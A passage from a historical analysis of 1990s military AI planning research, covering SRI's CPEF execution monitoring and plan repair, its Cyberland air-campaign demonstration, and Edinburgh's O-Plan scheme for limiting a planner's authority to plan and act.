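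When an assumption was violated, CPEF could alert the user, repair the plan or run a standard operating procedure. The domain model specified in advance which response applied to which condition, so the people who wrote it decided which reports went to an officer and which went straight to the planner, as with the procedures in Cypress. In the invented plan, an officer is alerted to the loss of overflight rights, but the report about the launchers' radars starts a repair automatically. The repair would start automatically whether it replaced two missions or forty, because the response depended on the kind of condition and not on how much of the plan would have to change.

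A CPEF plan may rest on a great many conditions, and an officer alerted to every change would soon stop reading the alerts if SRI had set every response to "alert the user". A later paper, *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, proposes reducing unwanted alarms by estimating the value of each alert, but CPEF made no such estimate.

### Watching the options a planner rejected

CPEF's algorithm covered only the operators that the planner had chosen. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, described a way to watch the rejected operators too. They used "rationale" to mean the reasons for the planner's decisions. Their program, which worked with Carnegie Mellon University's Prodigy planner, watched only the facts that had influenced those decisions.

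The work on Prodigy mainly addressed changes that happen during planning, which can take hours or days for a large military operation. Prodigy therefore checked for changes at the end of each planning cycle, or every few cycles if the user preferred. CPEF needed this less because it planned so quickly, and its monitors were more useful in the days between making the plan and flying the missions.

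Veloso and her co-authors distinguished plan-based monitors from alternative-based ones. If a planner has decided to land a helicopter in Pittsburgh because Washington, the better choice, is under cloud, a plan-based monitor watches the weather in Pittsburgh, because fog there would ruin the plan. An alternative-based monitor watches the weather in Washington, because the planner may switch to landing there if it clears. CPEF's assumption monitors were all plan-based. If its planner had ruled out a breach through sector B because of a missile battery there, and the enemy then moved the battery away, the generated monitors would not have prompted it to reconsider sector B.

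A monitor in Prodigy could lead the planner to add something to the plan, cut something from it, or jump to a different plan that it had considered earlier. In one example, from air campaign planning, the goal is to make a river impassable, so the planner sets a subgoal to destroy each crossing that troops could use. If a report identifies a crossing that nobody knew about, the planner adds a subgoal for it. If someone else disables a crossing, the planner cuts whatever it had planned for that one.

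Three small sets of experiments tested the idea:

- In the first, the planner had to build a chain of up to 30 steps. At the start, or after 10 or 20 planning steps, the experimenters changed the world so that a much shorter plan became possible. With monitors, Prodigy found a plan more quickly, and it saved the most time when the change came early.
- In the second, a condition that the planner could not restore became false. Prodigy switched to an alternative and produced a correct plan, but without monitoring it produced a faulty one.
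- The third covered conditions that apply to every member of a group, such as every river crossing. Again the planner needed monitors to produce a correct plan when the group grew.

These results show that the method works as intended, but not how often it would help, because the experimenters set up the first test so that switching always helped. Sensing also added almost no overhead in these small problems. Veloso and colleagues recognised that the overhead might become large with many monitors, and an air campaign planner that keeps every rejected option would have a great many. Fritz objects that the method requires knowing how good an alternative is before the planner has worked it out in detail. In an air campaign, a breach through sector B may look better until the staff discover how many tankers it needs.

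Veloso's team described a stage of deliberation after a monitor fires, in which the planner would consider whether the change was worth acting on before altering the plan. They had not yet developed this stage, and they regarded it as the most critical question for their later work. CPEF had no such stage either, because its domain model already specified how to respond.

Fritz reports that in 1986 Doyle and colleagues proposed four grounds for choosing which conditions to watch: how uncertain a condition is, whether later actions depend on it, how important it is, and how easily the plan could recover if it failed. Fritz finds that dependence has received the most attention. CPEF fits this pattern. Its algorithm traced dependence carefully, used the domain model as a rough guide to importance, and did not consider how hard recovery would be.

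Fritz also reports three objections that Craig Boutilier made in 2000 to existing methods of monitoring preconditions. The methods ignored the resources that monitoring uses, errors in the sensors, and the possibility that a condition that is false now will be true again when it matters. Boutilier's example was a traffic jam on a road that the driver won't reach for several hours. All three objections seem to apply to CPEF, although its treatment of weather partly answers the one about timing. If the neutral country in the invented plan withdrew overflight rights on the first day and restored them on the second, the monitor would fire even though the strike force could have flown its original route.

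Boutilier's own method treats monitoring as a decision under uncertainty. At each stage of the plan, the program chooses which conditions to check, then whether to continue or switch to the best available alternative. It needs the probability that each condition will fail, the reliability of each sensor and the value of the alternative. Computing an exact solution takes too long except for very short plans, but in his experiments approximations handled plans of hundreds of steps with little loss of quality. Fritz doubts that the necessary numbers are easy to obtain. They are even harder to obtain for an air campaign, because the enemy has an incentive to make such estimates wrong.

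### Counting failures

When a failure was reported, the Plan Manager had to judge whether it mattered. Myers wrote that AI researchers had generally recognised only two types of failure. In a precondition failure, a condition that an action requires is not met when the action is due, as when a ship is due to dock in an allied port but has no permission to enter. In an action failure, the action is carried out but does not have its intended effect, as when a mission misses its target. Many systems started a repair when either occurred. In CPEF the failure of an individual action was, in Myers's words, "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a repair. She added two more types, aggregate and unattributable failures.

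An aggregate failure is a set of action failures that matters as a whole, even though each alone may not. Good planners expect some missions to fail and schedule more than the objective needs. One CPEF plan sent a group of missions against missile sites to open a sector to other aircraft, and the Plan Manager started a repair when the number of failed missions passed a set threshold. The Plan Manager could not derive this threshold from the dependency structure, which showed that opening the sector depended on these missions but not how many failures the plan could tolerate. SRI had to supply that information separately, as a simple set of rules for air campaigns.

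The threshold strongly affects how often the system repairs the plan. Suppose that eight missions attack the missile sites, and that each has an 80% chance of success regardless of how the others do. The chance that all eight succeed is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. A system that repairs the plan after any failure will therefore do so in about 83% of runs, even though the planners allowed for the one or two failures expected on average. If the system waits for more than two failures, it starts a repair in only about 20% of runs.

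A higher threshold also leaves more real problems unrepaired. Suppose the defences are much stronger than the staff believed, and each mission has only a 50% chance of success. The next table shows how often each rule would start a repair in the two cases.

| Repair starts after | Missions 80% likely to succeed | Missions 50% likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 83% of runs | Over 99% |
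| More than one failure | 50% | 96% |
| More than two failures | 20% | 86% |
| More than three failures | 6% | 64% |

Waiting for more than two failures avoids most needless repairs and still catches most of the bad days. Waiting for more than three almost eliminates needless repairs but misses more than a third of the bad days. Which rule is better depends on how harmful it is to redirect crews needlessly, compared with sending other aircraft into a sector where the launchers still work. With indirect execution, both mistakes can be serious.

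A threshold that suits eight missions is too low for twenty. With twenty missions, each 80% likely to succeed, more than two fail in about 79% of runs, so the rule would again start a repair on most ordinary days. Missions also tend to fail together. If all the risk came from fog that grounds the whole group one night in five, the "any failure" and "more than two" rules would both start a repair on exactly those nights.

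Late reports complicate the count further. Suppose two missions have failed, five have succeeded and one has not reported. If more than two failures trigger a repair, whether a repair starts depends on the missing report. Counting that mission as a failure risks a needless repair, and counting it as a success risks sending the next wave of aircraft into danger. Waiting for the report leaves the staff less time to change the order.

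Myers saw that failures have to be counted in relation to the plan's objectives. Three failures among missions against the same air-defence network probably matter, whereas three scattered across the campaign may not. She planned more complex monitors that would detect related events, such as more than two failed missions against one key installation, several missile launches in one sector, or reconnaissance flights followed by troop movements. SRI did not build them before the programme ended.

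It did not test any thresholds either. SIMFLEX would have made a first test possible, because a user could set how often each kind of action succeeded, failed or returned no information. CPEF also recorded the failures and repairs in each run, which SRI intended to use to measure how well different repair strategies worked. But Myers called SIMFLEX a "zero-fidelity" simulator, and it kept no record of the state of the simulated world. It could not make the next mission more dangerous when a radar survived, so a user who wanted related failures would have had to arrange them by hand.

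Counting does not help identify an unattributable failure, which is a judgement that the plan is not working even though no single action has failed. In Myers's example, a commander declares that the breach has failed although each of its missions succeeded. Myers gave two possible explanations. The operators may not describe the real world accurately enough, so that destroying the listed targets does not open the sector. Or the commander may be cautious and want more certainty that the defences are down before sending crews through.

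These explanations call for different repairs. A few more missions of the same kind may satisfy a cautious commander, but they are likely to fail again if the operators are wrong. The planner cannot tell, because the missions already count as a success in its model. Only someone who can see beyond the model, for example by noticing that enemy fighters are still taking off, can tell which explanation is right.

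In CPEF, people made every judgement of this type. Myers noted that a program could also make them, using a function that scored how well the campaign was going. Someone would have to decide what the function measured and how low the score could fall before a repair began. SRI did not write such a function, so if the person assessing the campaign missed a problem or did not report his doubts, the Plan Manager kept tracking the plan as a success.

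## How CPEF repaired a plan, and who decided in its 1998 demonstration

Once the Plan Manager or a user judged that a failure mattered, CPEF repaired the plan much as SIPE had, by removing the wedge of tasks under the failed task and planning that task again. SRI extended this method so that a user could pick the task to replace, the planner could add or remove tasks as threats appeared and disappeared, and a user could advise the planner on the kind of repair to make. Myers's final report includes step-by-step instructions for demonstrating the system, from which one can work out when a person decided on a change and when CPEF changed the plan without anyone's approval.

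### What SRI added to plan repair

SIPE began its repairs wherever a condition had become false, so it had no starting point after an unattributable failure. SRI therefore let users mark any task in the plan for replacement. CPEF then removed everything under the marked task and generated a new subplan for it.

The user has to judge how much of the plan to mark. In the invented plan with 12 missions, marking the missile threat replaces two missions, marking the breach replaces five, and marking the whole objective replaces all 12. A commander who feels that the breach isn't working may not know which of these would help. Replanning might also produce the same result, because nothing in the planner's model has changed and the operators that applied before still apply. Myers does not explain what would stop the planner from choosing them again.

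SRI's second addition let an operator create a varying number of tasks. For example, a commander wants to defend every friendly place that the enemy threatens, however many there are. The operator Protect-all-threatened-cogs therefore had a task template with a condition, instead of the fixed list of tasks in other operators. (A COG is a centre of gravity, in this case a friendly place that the commander must hold.) The planner created one defence task for each place that met the condition.

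SIPE-2's existing repair methods did not cover these sets. If the enemy starts to threaten a seventh airfield, patrols over the first six still protect them, so nothing in the existing plan fails, but the plan lacks a task for the seventh. With SRI's extension, CPEF added a task for each place that newly met the condition and removed the tasks for places that no longer met it. Prodigy did something similar after a report of a new river crossing. Automatic removal is riskier than automatic addition, because if a report that a threat has gone is wrong, CPEF has already removed the patrol that would have met it.

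### Steering the planner with advice

Marking a task shows the planner where to work but not what to do there. SRI used the Advisable Planner, a module on top of SIPE-2, to let users give that guidance. Most planners let a user set only the goals. Some also let the user choose operators and objects one at a time, but Myers thought this too detailed for people who wanted to work at a strategic level. Advice fell between these two levels of detail. A user could recommend how to carry out a type of task and with which forces, or list a few tasks that the plan had to include. Advice in CPEF included using F-15C fighters for all patrols directly over airfields and disabling missile defences by attacking the launchers.

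SRI loaded some sets of advice in advance. Users could create more with MasterMind, a tool from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, which displayed a menu of phrases and then another for each choice. After selecting "Breach IADS at" (an IADS is an integrated air defence system), the user picked a sector from a list. The menus prevented users from entering advice that the planner could not interpret, but also from expressing concerns that the menu writers had not foreseen, such as a diplomatic objection to bombing a certain area. The menus were tied to one scenario, so SRI had to change the geography and add phrases when it moved CPEF to another.

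Users of the Advisable Planner had always been able to change their advice, but the planner then regenerated the whole plan. Myers objected that nobody could guarantee that the parts a user had already approved would survive. SRI had since developed incremental advice change under the ARPA-Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative. The user adds or withdraws a piece of advice, and the planner makes the smallest set of changes that satisfies the revised advice. SRI extended this in CPEF so that users could also change their advice during a repair.

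Conservative repair also spares staff from rechecking an entire plan when someone changes one preference, but only if they can see which parts have changed. CPEF could highlight the tasks that a given piece of advice had influenced and list the advice behind any one task. For comparing an old plan with a new one, the instructions mention only a bird's-eye view, a low-resolution diagram of the entire plan.

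### The Cyberland demonstration

The final demonstration used the JFACC programme's fictional war on the island of Cyberland. The enemy has launched a ground attack towards oil fields from Sentani, a sector in the northeast of West Cyberland, and its supplies and follow-on forces are also there. The air commander decides to breach the air defences at Sentani, although they are relatively strong, because friendly troops will soon need many sorties there. A breach would also help the navy control the sea lanes north of the island.

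A demonstrator, playing the user, loaded a prepared set of advice and used MasterMind to add two more pieces, to breach at Sentani and to meet any threatened air strike with patrols along the border. The planner then refined the plan one level at a time. The first level's goals were defensive and then offensive air superiority. The next level's three tasks were to defend against all threats, breach the defences and extend air superiority. After the fourth level, the demonstrator let the planner finish by itself. Myers recommended starting level by level because it made the process easier to explain to an audience.

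The plan then changed four times. The table also includes a change from the June 1998 demonstration, which used the same fictional war.

| Change to the plan | What triggered it | Who decided | What CPEF asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on enemy runways, before execution | The user wanted a more offensive plan | The user | Nothing; the user changed the advice |
| Patrol to protect the carrier Kennedy, before execution | A report that anti-ship missiles were within range of it | SRI, which had set the response in advance | Nothing |
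| Rescue mission, during execution | A report of a downed pilot | SRI, which had written the procedure in advance | Nothing |
| Wider breach, during execution | The user's report that the breach at Sentani had failed | The user | Whether to ignore the failure, repair automatically or repair with advice |
| Attacks on command posts, during execution (June) | A report that new air-defence missiles might be in Sentani | The commander in the story | Nothing; the commander decided and CPEF made the repair |

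#### Strikes on runways

The original plan conserved striking power for Sentani. It put patrols along the border, jammed the enemy's radars, and sent special forces against two isolated, poorly protected early-warning sites. The demonstrator then withdrew the advice to avoid pre-emptive attacks and selected advice to strike runways and concentrate on airbases, and CPEF changed the plan accordingly. In the scenario, the commander knows that these strikes will use sorties that could have supported the ground troops, but prefers the new plan because it limits what the enemy can do.

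The planner could not have made that choice, because it had no measure of how good a plan was. At the June demonstration, someone suggested giving it such measures so it could search for better and better plans. Myers thought this would be valuable but would need air campaign experts to help define the measures.

#### The patrol over the Kennedy

In the story, intelligence staff have been tracking a small shipment of Exocet anti-ship missiles. Early reports predicted that it would go south to Nojimsan airbase. Shortly before the campaign starts, a new report places the missiles at Frans Kaisiepo airbase in the north, within range of the aircraft carrier Kennedy. The plan contains a step for the Kennedy labelled "Unthreatened", meaning that defending the carrier requires no action.

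1. The demonstrator entered the fact that a threat to the Kennedy now came from Frans Kaisiepo.
2. An assumption monitor, which CPEF had generated from the plan, matched this fact. Its set response was to repair the plan.
3. The Plan Manager sent a request to the Plan Repair module, which ran the Planner.
4. The Planner copied the existing defence tasks into a new version of the plan, created one more for the Kennedy, refined it through four levels and added a patrol over the ship.
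5. The new version replaced the old one in the Plan Manager.

The whole process took about a minute, and the demonstrator did nothing after step 1. During the repair, a window showed a running log, in the planner's notation, of each task the planner copied and each condition that no longer held. An engineer could follow this log, but an air commander would have struggled to learn from it that some fighters had been reassigned.

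SRI's library contained other ways to defend a threatened place besides adding a patrol. A commander who had just asked for a more offensive plan might have preferred to bomb Frans Kaisiepo. He might also have asked whether the carrier needed the patrol, since the Navy has its own aircraft for defending the fleet. The planner also could not check that fighters and tankers were available.

#### The downed pilot

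A monitor that SRI had written by hand triggered the search and rescue mission. When the demonstrator typed in a report of a downed pilot, the monitor started a standard procedure, and the Plan Manager began to track the rescue alongside the main plan. The report placed the pilot in "Yuma sector", probably a leftover from CPEF's previous scenario, which was set in the western United States and Mexico.

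The rescue was the only change that left the main plan alone, so an automatic response did the least harm there. But in a real war it could be the hardest change for a commander to delegate, because a rescue sends more crews towards the defences that shot down the first one, and someone has to weigh their lives against the pilot's.

#### The failed breach

The demonstrator next told CPEF that the breach at Sentani had failed. When tracking reached the step that checked the breach, the user could ignore the problem, let CPEF repair the plan automatically, or advise on the repair. Myers told demonstrators to choose the third option. The planner then displayed the current advice, and the demonstrator selected two more items, to breach in two places and to make the second breach at Rockatoon, the sector to the west. The new plan arrived several minutes later. The Plan Manager matched it against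 what had already happened under the old plan and continued tracking.

In the story, bad weather over Sentani has stopped many of the sorties, and conditions are somewhat better over Rockatoon. Extending the attack westward uses the idle aircraft, opens the enemy's capital to attack sooner, and forces the enemy to defend more places. CPEF received none of this information, only the fact that the breach had failed. An automatic repair would presumably have followed the existing advice to breach at Sentani, and so might have sent new missions into the same bad weather. Of all the changes in the demonstration, this one best illustrates what a person could add, because the user had a reason that was not in the planner's model and a way to act on it.

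The three choices, however, were ways of going about a repair rather than finished repairs to pick from. Someone deciding whether to ignore the failure would want to know how many missions a repair would change and which crews were already flying, but Myers describes no display of such information at the moment of choice. The possible repairs varied widely. After an aggregate failure against a group of missile sites, for example, the user could advise the planner either to attack the sites again or to change the whole plan so that nobody needed to fly through that sector.

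#### The June report of new missiles

During plan execution in the June demonstration, an intelligence report arrived that Soviet-designed SA-11 surface-to-air missiles might be in Sentani. The commander in the scenario decided to attack the command and communication facilities that would support the missiles. Those attacks could start almost at once because nobody had to find the launchers first. CPEF then added the missions to the plan.

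Like the Exocet report, this was news about enemy missiles, but here a person decided and CPEF only worked out the consequences. The difference is probably due to what the plan already contained. The patrol over the Kennedy served a goal the commander had already approved, the defence of every threatened place. Nothing in the existing plan called for attacking command posts because of launchers that might not exist.

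### Installing a repaired plan

The demonstrator loaded the original plan into the Plan Manager with a menu command, which amounted to approving it. The instructions have no equivalent step for repaired plans, which went into the Plan Manager automatically after both the Kennedy repair and the breach repair. If the user disliked the result, the remedy was to change the advice and start another repair. When each repair takes minutes and people are already acting on the plan, a second repair could mean redirecting the same aircraft twice.

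CPEF did not command any aircraft, so someone would have had to turn a repaired plan into new orders, and that person could have refused. But by then the Plan Manager would have been tracking missions that nobody was going to fly, and it might have treated the missing reports as a problem. An approval step before a repaired plan was installed would have kept CPEF's plan and the staff's plan the same. It would have added little time, since the repairs took from one to several minutes.

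People who received the plan through the JFACC programme's shared software saw less of the reasoning behind it than CPEF users did. SRI's translator converted CPEF's plans into the programme's common format, which was poorly suited to recording the planner's reasons. The translated plan omitted the choice of operator behind each task, the advice that had influenced it, and the alternative strategies available to the planner. Most of what remained was plain text that people could read but other programs could not interpret. When PlanGen, the programme's main planning system, requested a plan or a repair from CPEF, CPEF returned only one option, so an officer receiving it could accept or reject it but had no alternative to compare it with.

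CPEF's own interface was also split among several tools. The user changed advice in SIPE-2, typed Lisp expressions into PRS to enter reports, and viewed monitors in a separate editor. Myers recognised that a finished system would need a single point of entry.

### Plan sizes and times

The planner took about 30 seconds to go from the fourth level of the Cyberland plan to the seventeenth and last level. Myers puts the plans for the June demonstration at about 2,200 nodes, the low end of her general figure of several thousand. Her figures for depth also vary. The final report lists 17 levels for the demonstration, up to 25 in its general description, and 10 to 35 for each phase of a campaign. Elsewhere she put the maximum at over 30. The numbers may refer to different versions of the knowledge base, or to plans with different amounts of detail.

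All these plans were narrow. The goal in the final demonstration was air superiority on the first day of the first phase. For a longer campaign, the planner completed one phase before it began the next, and Myers reported that this became impractical for large plans because planning slowed considerably as plans got deeper. In June, SRI kept the plans small by leaving out the detailed planning for extending air superiority beyond the breach. Storing one plan in the programme's shared plan server still took almost 15 minutes, so SRI loaded the plans before the demonstration began. Because of this delay, SRI's own demonstrations in June also did not use the live connection it had built to PlanGen.

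Repair was slower than planning. Adding one patrol took about a minute and widening the breach took several, while generating most of the original plan took half a minute. These rough times come from notes for demonstrators, and the repair times may include delays from passing messages between programs. Even so, they are evidence against the idea that repair saves time. One possible cause appears in the log of the Kennedy repair, where the planner went through many existing defence tasks before adding the new one.

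### How much the demonstrations prove

Myers (1998), in *Towards a Framework for Continuous Planning and Execution*, wrote that SRI had successfully used CPEF to generate, execute and repair complex air-superiority plans in a simulated environment called SIMFLEX. SRI built SIMFLEX because nobody could test CPEF in a real campaign and the JFACC programme's managers had not identified a suitable simulator. SRI meant to replace it when a better one became available.

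To set up SIMFLEX, a user supplied only the names and arguments of the possible actions and of the conditions that the plan might test. SRI wrote tools that extracted these from CPEF's knowledge bases. SIMFLEX then created a small procedure for each action and ran a plan by going from node to node, executing the procedure for each. Users could set the actions' success rates and durations, and could override either setting for a single action or a whole class.

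This simulation took little work to build and was good enough to exercise CPEF's tracking and repair. But because it kept no record of the simulated world, users could not judge from it whether a repair was good. Suppose a user sets every mission to succeed 80% of the time, and the breach at Sentani fails. Repeating the breach with ten new missions produces two more failures on average, while ignoring the problem adds no missions and so no failures. Later flights through Sentani succeed 80% of the time in both cases, even if the launchers there still work. Myers intended to compare repair strategies by their speed and by how well they prevented later failures. With those settings, ignoring a failed breach would have ranked best. A user could lower the success rate by hand for flights through Sentani, but would then be setting the result that the experiment was meant to measure.

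SRI ran none of these experiments before the programme ended. At the end of the final demonstration, a window listed the failed breach, the user's decision to repair the plan with advice, and the result, "success". That result does not show that a wider breach would have worked against real defences.

The failures in the script also arrived one at a time, which suited CPEF because it finished each repair before starting the next. If each of the 231 changes logged on 13 February 1991, during the Gulf War, had needed a three-minute repair, the planner would have taken more than 11 hours. Many were probably too small to need a planner, but a system that handles one problem at a time would soon fall behind on a day with many failures.

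There is better evidence that SRI's planning knowledge was not tailored to one scenario. The December 1997 demonstration used a war over a large land mass, while Cyberland was a small island. SRI adapted the knowledge bases in only four or five working days, mostly to group targets into networks. The operators, which contain the strategies, needed no changes, which surprised Myers. The same strategies could therefore produce a plan for a very different place, but experienced air planners would have had to judge whether that plan was sensible, and Myers reports no such assessment.

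The demonstrations are even weaker evidence about human direction. The instructions told the user what to select at every decision, so the run shows that a person could direct a repair, but not that officers would do it well. SRI could have run the same failed breach twice, once with automatic repair and once with advice, and asked air planners which plan they would rather fly. The final report describes no such trial.

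### Unfinished work

User guidance was one of four main topics in SRI's contract. Myers had scheduled it for the third year, but the programme ended after 20 months. The advice features in CPEF were an early start on this topic and built on the work for the Planning Initiative.

In the third year she wanted to extend advice from the plan itself to the process of planning and carrying it out. A commander could have told CPEF to plan the sorties in one sector in full detail, to check that the plan did not commit too many aircraft, or to wait for new intelligence before planning another sector. During execution he could have ordered a 24-hour delay to every mission in a sector, or asked for three options for the breach that traded risk against resources. Those options would have given him actual plans to compare, which the choices in the 1998 demonstration did not.

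Myers also wanted the planner to consider the drawbacks of switching plans. Her example was a commander who sees that the current plan is no longer the best but keeps to it because the forces have already deployed. CPEF did not represent these drawbacks.

SRI also intended to give users a say before anything went wrong. When information was uncertain but there were only a few possibilities, the planner could prepare an alternative plan for each, as SIPE-2 could already do in a limited way. Myers's example was a threat to a carrier from one of a small number of bases. With more possibilities, SRI intended to show the user a list and ask which ones to plan for. The Exocet story would have been a good test, because the missiles might have gone to either of two bases. With a plan for each, the staff could have reviewed the response to a northern threat before the report came in.

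### Why the programme ended

Colonel Daniel McCorry, the officer who saw CPEF at SRI shortly before the original programme ended, was managing its successor by 2000. In *Bringing Control Theory to C2*, he and Morse, the programme's chief technologist, later wrote that the programme had set out to apply AI planning and scheduling to the air operations centre and its daily tasking order, but other service programmes turned out to be doing similar work. DARPA's role was to pursue radical ideas, so the programme needed a new one. The reason they gave for the change had nothing to do with how well the software worked.

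Myers gave a different account of what had gone wrong, in a list of obstacles meant to help whoever planned the next programme. People came to regard CPEF as a planning project because it could produce plans and the programme needed them, but SRI was mainly interested in managing a plan over time. The second phase of the programme concentrated on creating a single plan and almost entirely neglected execution. The organisers decided only weeks before the June demonstration to include changes during execution, and they supplied neither a simulator nor a script of events to respond to. SRI also had to refine every plan down to the tasking order, so it could not show CPEF filling in details as the situation developed.

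Integration took up much of the remaining time. The JFACC programme did not settle the format for shared plans until just before the June demonstration, and SRI could not run the complete system at its own site until the weekend before. SRI therefore did much of its debugging after arriving at the demonstration. Myers wrote that demonstrations, travel and documentation took far more of a small project's resources than she had expected and left too little time for the research.

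Myers had an interest in explaining why SRI had not finished, but her account fits the official one and makes the official reason for ending the old programme look awkward. McCorry and Morse described that programme as an effort to automate the tasking order, and ended it because others were already doing that. If Myers was right, the programme itself had narrowed the work to that task and sidelined continuous repair, which may have been less common elsewhere.

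The new programme replaced AI planning with control theory, the mathematics used in autopilots and chemical plants. Its researchers addressed two problems that SRI had left open. Every team had to test its software against an independently built simulation and vary the conditions, for instance with missing reports or unexpected enemy actions, until performance broke down. One approach also measured how much each new plan differed from the last, for example by its effect on logistics, so the software could reject a large change expected to bring only a modest improvement. Fritz later recommended measuring disruption numerically, as this approach did.

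McCorry and Morse wanted commanders to know how critical a coming decision was, which missing piece of information mattered most, and whether many good options remained. CPEF's user had none of this information when deciding how to respond to the breach. The new programme was to produce research papers, not working prototypes. When McCorry and Morse wrote, it was about halfway through an 18-month first stage and had only preliminary results.

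SRI based its monitoring work for DARPA's Small Unit Operations programme on CPEF modules. SRI and the University of Oregon also planned to build a system for managing reconnaissance on top of CPEF. They intended to start with the tracking, monitoring and simulation, and Myers mentioned plan repair only as a possibility for later.

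## O-Plan's limits on a planner's authority to plan and to act

CPEF's user could steer some repairs, but nobody had to approve the result before CPEF installed it. Austin Tate, Brian Drabble and Jeff Dalton developed O-Plan (Open Planning Architecture) at the University of Edinburgh in the 1990s, with money from the ARPA-Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative. They proposed that a commander should set limits on the software's authority in advance. The commander would tell the planner which parts of a problem to work on and in how much detail, and would separately release parts of the plan for execution.

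### Three roles, each with its own agenda

O-Plan divided the work among three programs, which the Edinburgh group called agents. A person used the task assignment agent to state what had to be done. The planner worked out how to do it, and the execution agent dispatched the actions and reported what happened. Real jobs involve many more people and systems, but the group used only three agents so that it could study how they should work together.

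Each agent kept its own version of the plan and an agenda of the issues still open in it. An issue on the planner's agenda might be a task not yet broken down, a condition that no step satisfied, or a conflict over a resource. The planner repeatedly chose an issue and ran the routine that dealt with it, which could add more issues. Because O-Plan stored the agenda as part of the plan, one agent could give another an unfinished plan without losing track of the remaining work.

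Agents sent each other what Tate (1993), in *Authority Management*, called plan patches. A patch contained a piece of a plan, its open issues, and the place where it fitted into the receiver's plan. Before accepting a patch, the receiver checked that it could interpret the piece, handle the issues and find the place. It then added the issues to its agenda. For example, the task assignment agent might send the planner the task of evacuating a town, with the open issue of how to do it. The planner would eventually send truck journeys to the execution agent, along with the conditions to watch. If a journey failed, the planner would receive the failure as a new issue.

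A patch could specify its place by clock time, which all the agents shared. Tate thought it would sometimes be better to specify the patch's purpose, because a time alone gave the receiver little idea of why the patch had to go there.

In 1993 the execution agent could only dispatch actions and report faults in the conditions it had been given to watch. Tate expected that sending errors back up to the planner as patches would take more work than sending tasks down.

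### Options, phases and levels

Tate's scheme for managing authority let the person at the task assignment agent refer to parts of a plan in three ways:

- An option is one version of the problem, with its own task, its own assumptions about the world and its own plan. The person could create as many as required.
- A phase is one of the main actions or events in the task, such as deploying the force.
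- A level is a degree of detail in the plan.

For each phase, the planner would work down to the authorised level and then stop. The open issues would stay on its agenda, and if the person later authorised a deeper level, the planner would resume from there. The person would authorise execution separately, also phase by phase.

Tate illustrated this with the evacuation of civilians from Pacifica, an imaginary island. American planning staffs divide such an operation into phases in which they mobilise the force, deploy it, employ it, sustain it and finally end the operation. Tate distinguished six levels of detail:

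1. The type and scale of the mission
2. The threats and their locations
3. The operations, the forces and their destinations
4. The deployment of every unit
5. The locations and the length of the main movements
6. The remaining movements by air and sea

A plan that stops at level 3 is a concept plan, and one that reaches level 6 is a detailed operation plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, control the process by sending the commander a series of orders. Tate translated a simplified version of these orders into O-Plan's terms:

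| Order | Planning allowed to | Phases that may be executed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Level 3 | None |
| Planning | Level 6 | None |
| Alert | Level 6 | Mobilisation |
| Execute | Level 6 | All |

After a warning order, the planner could choose forces and destinations but not work out how every unit would travel. After an alert order, it could plan everything in detail, but the troops could only mobilise.

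Tate limited planning as well as execution mainly because planning can have effects of its own. If a government makes it known that it is preparing an operation, the other side may back down. A limit also saves the planner from working out the details of an option that the commander may reject.

Stopping a plan at level 3 leaves it unchecked against the facts that come in at lower levels. A commander could approve a set of forces and destinations, and the planner could then find at level 5 or 6 that the aircraft could not move them in time. The commander would have to reconsider the decision.

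What a level means also depends on the operator library. Tate, Drabble and Dalton (1995), in *An Engineer's Approach to the Application of Knowledge Based Planning and Scheduling*, the final report on the project's main contract, acknowledged that many of O-Plan's libraries had no clear hierarchy and that the group would have to rethink them. If one operator introduced helicopters at level 2 and another introduced trucks at level 4, permission to plan to level 3 would let the planner choose helicopters but not trucks, which no commander would have intended.

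Tate (1997), in *Multi-agent Planning via Mutually Constraining the Space of Behaviour*, proposed limiting the planner in a different way, by specifying which types of issue it could handle, which types of constraint it could change and how far it could change them. A commander could, for instance, let the planner decide the order of the journeys but reserve the choice of vehicle. The person could give permission with a task or as a default for all later work. At one extreme the person would plan the main steps and leave the details to the planner, and at the other the planner would do everything, with an occasional question. Tate expected most use to fall in between.

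### What Edinburgh built

Much of the scheme was not implemented for years. In 1993 a person used a simple menu to tell the planner when it could plan a task and when the plan could be executed. The 1995 release displayed the current authority at the top of this menu. In Tate and colleagues' example, the planner may plan every phase in unlimited detail but may not execute any of them. Tate's 1997 paper still described the limits by phase and level as something O-Plan "will support".

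*Generation of Multiple Qualitatively Different Plan Options* (Tate, Dalton and Levine, 1998) described a web demonstration in which the task assigner could limit O-Plan to a chosen level of detail for any plan option.

| Part of the scheme | State of the work |
|---|---|
| Separate options with their own tasks and assumptions | Built into the 1998 demonstration |
| Stopping at an authorised level | Built into the 1998 demonstration, for each option |
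| Different limits for different phases | Specified in 1993; not among the features listed in 1998 |
| Execution released phase by phase | Specified in 1993; not among the features listed in 1998 |
| Limits on the types of issue or constraint | Still being explored in 1997 |

The 1998 demonstration gave the task assigner more information than CPEF's user had when choosing a repair. It displayed the options in a table, with a column for each option and a row for each measure the task assigner had chosen. Coloured lights showed whether a plan was complete (green), had warnings to read (orange) or had problems that needed attention (red). In the scripted scenario, the task assigner has to treat injured people in three cities while a storm is forecast. He has O-Plan make one plan for clear weather and another for the storm, and compares them. When an explosion causes a gas leak in one of the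 cities, he splits the storm option into two options and adds the new tasks to one of them.

In an earlier experiment with the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, the institute's EXPECT program evaluated four plans that O-Plan had generated for a logistics problem. One plan needed only 1,154 logistics personnel, but its last forces would arrive on day 29. Another would get its last forces there by day 22 but needed 5,360 logistics personnel. A commander would have to decide whether saving seven days was worth about 4,200 more people.

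The group also tried consulting the user during planning. In a demonstration to the Planning Initiative's managers in May 1994, the user could choose between trucks and helicopters for a trip, pick the specific vehicle, and decide which earlier version of the plan to return to when the current one failed. These plans had only 15 to 25 actions. A person could not make all these choices in a plan with hundreds of actions, which is a good reason to set limits in advance.

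The 1995 report describes a military problem from an earlier demonstration on which O-Plan took 10 hours to find a plan. After the researchers wrote a rule that made it choose each military unit before planning that unit's deployment, it took 50 seconds. This shows that people who understand a problem can save a planner much pointless search, but it did not test how well they would have judged the resulting plan. The report also lists the representation of authority among the features the group had examined, but none of the experiments it then describes tests that feature.

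### How O-Plan repaired a running plan

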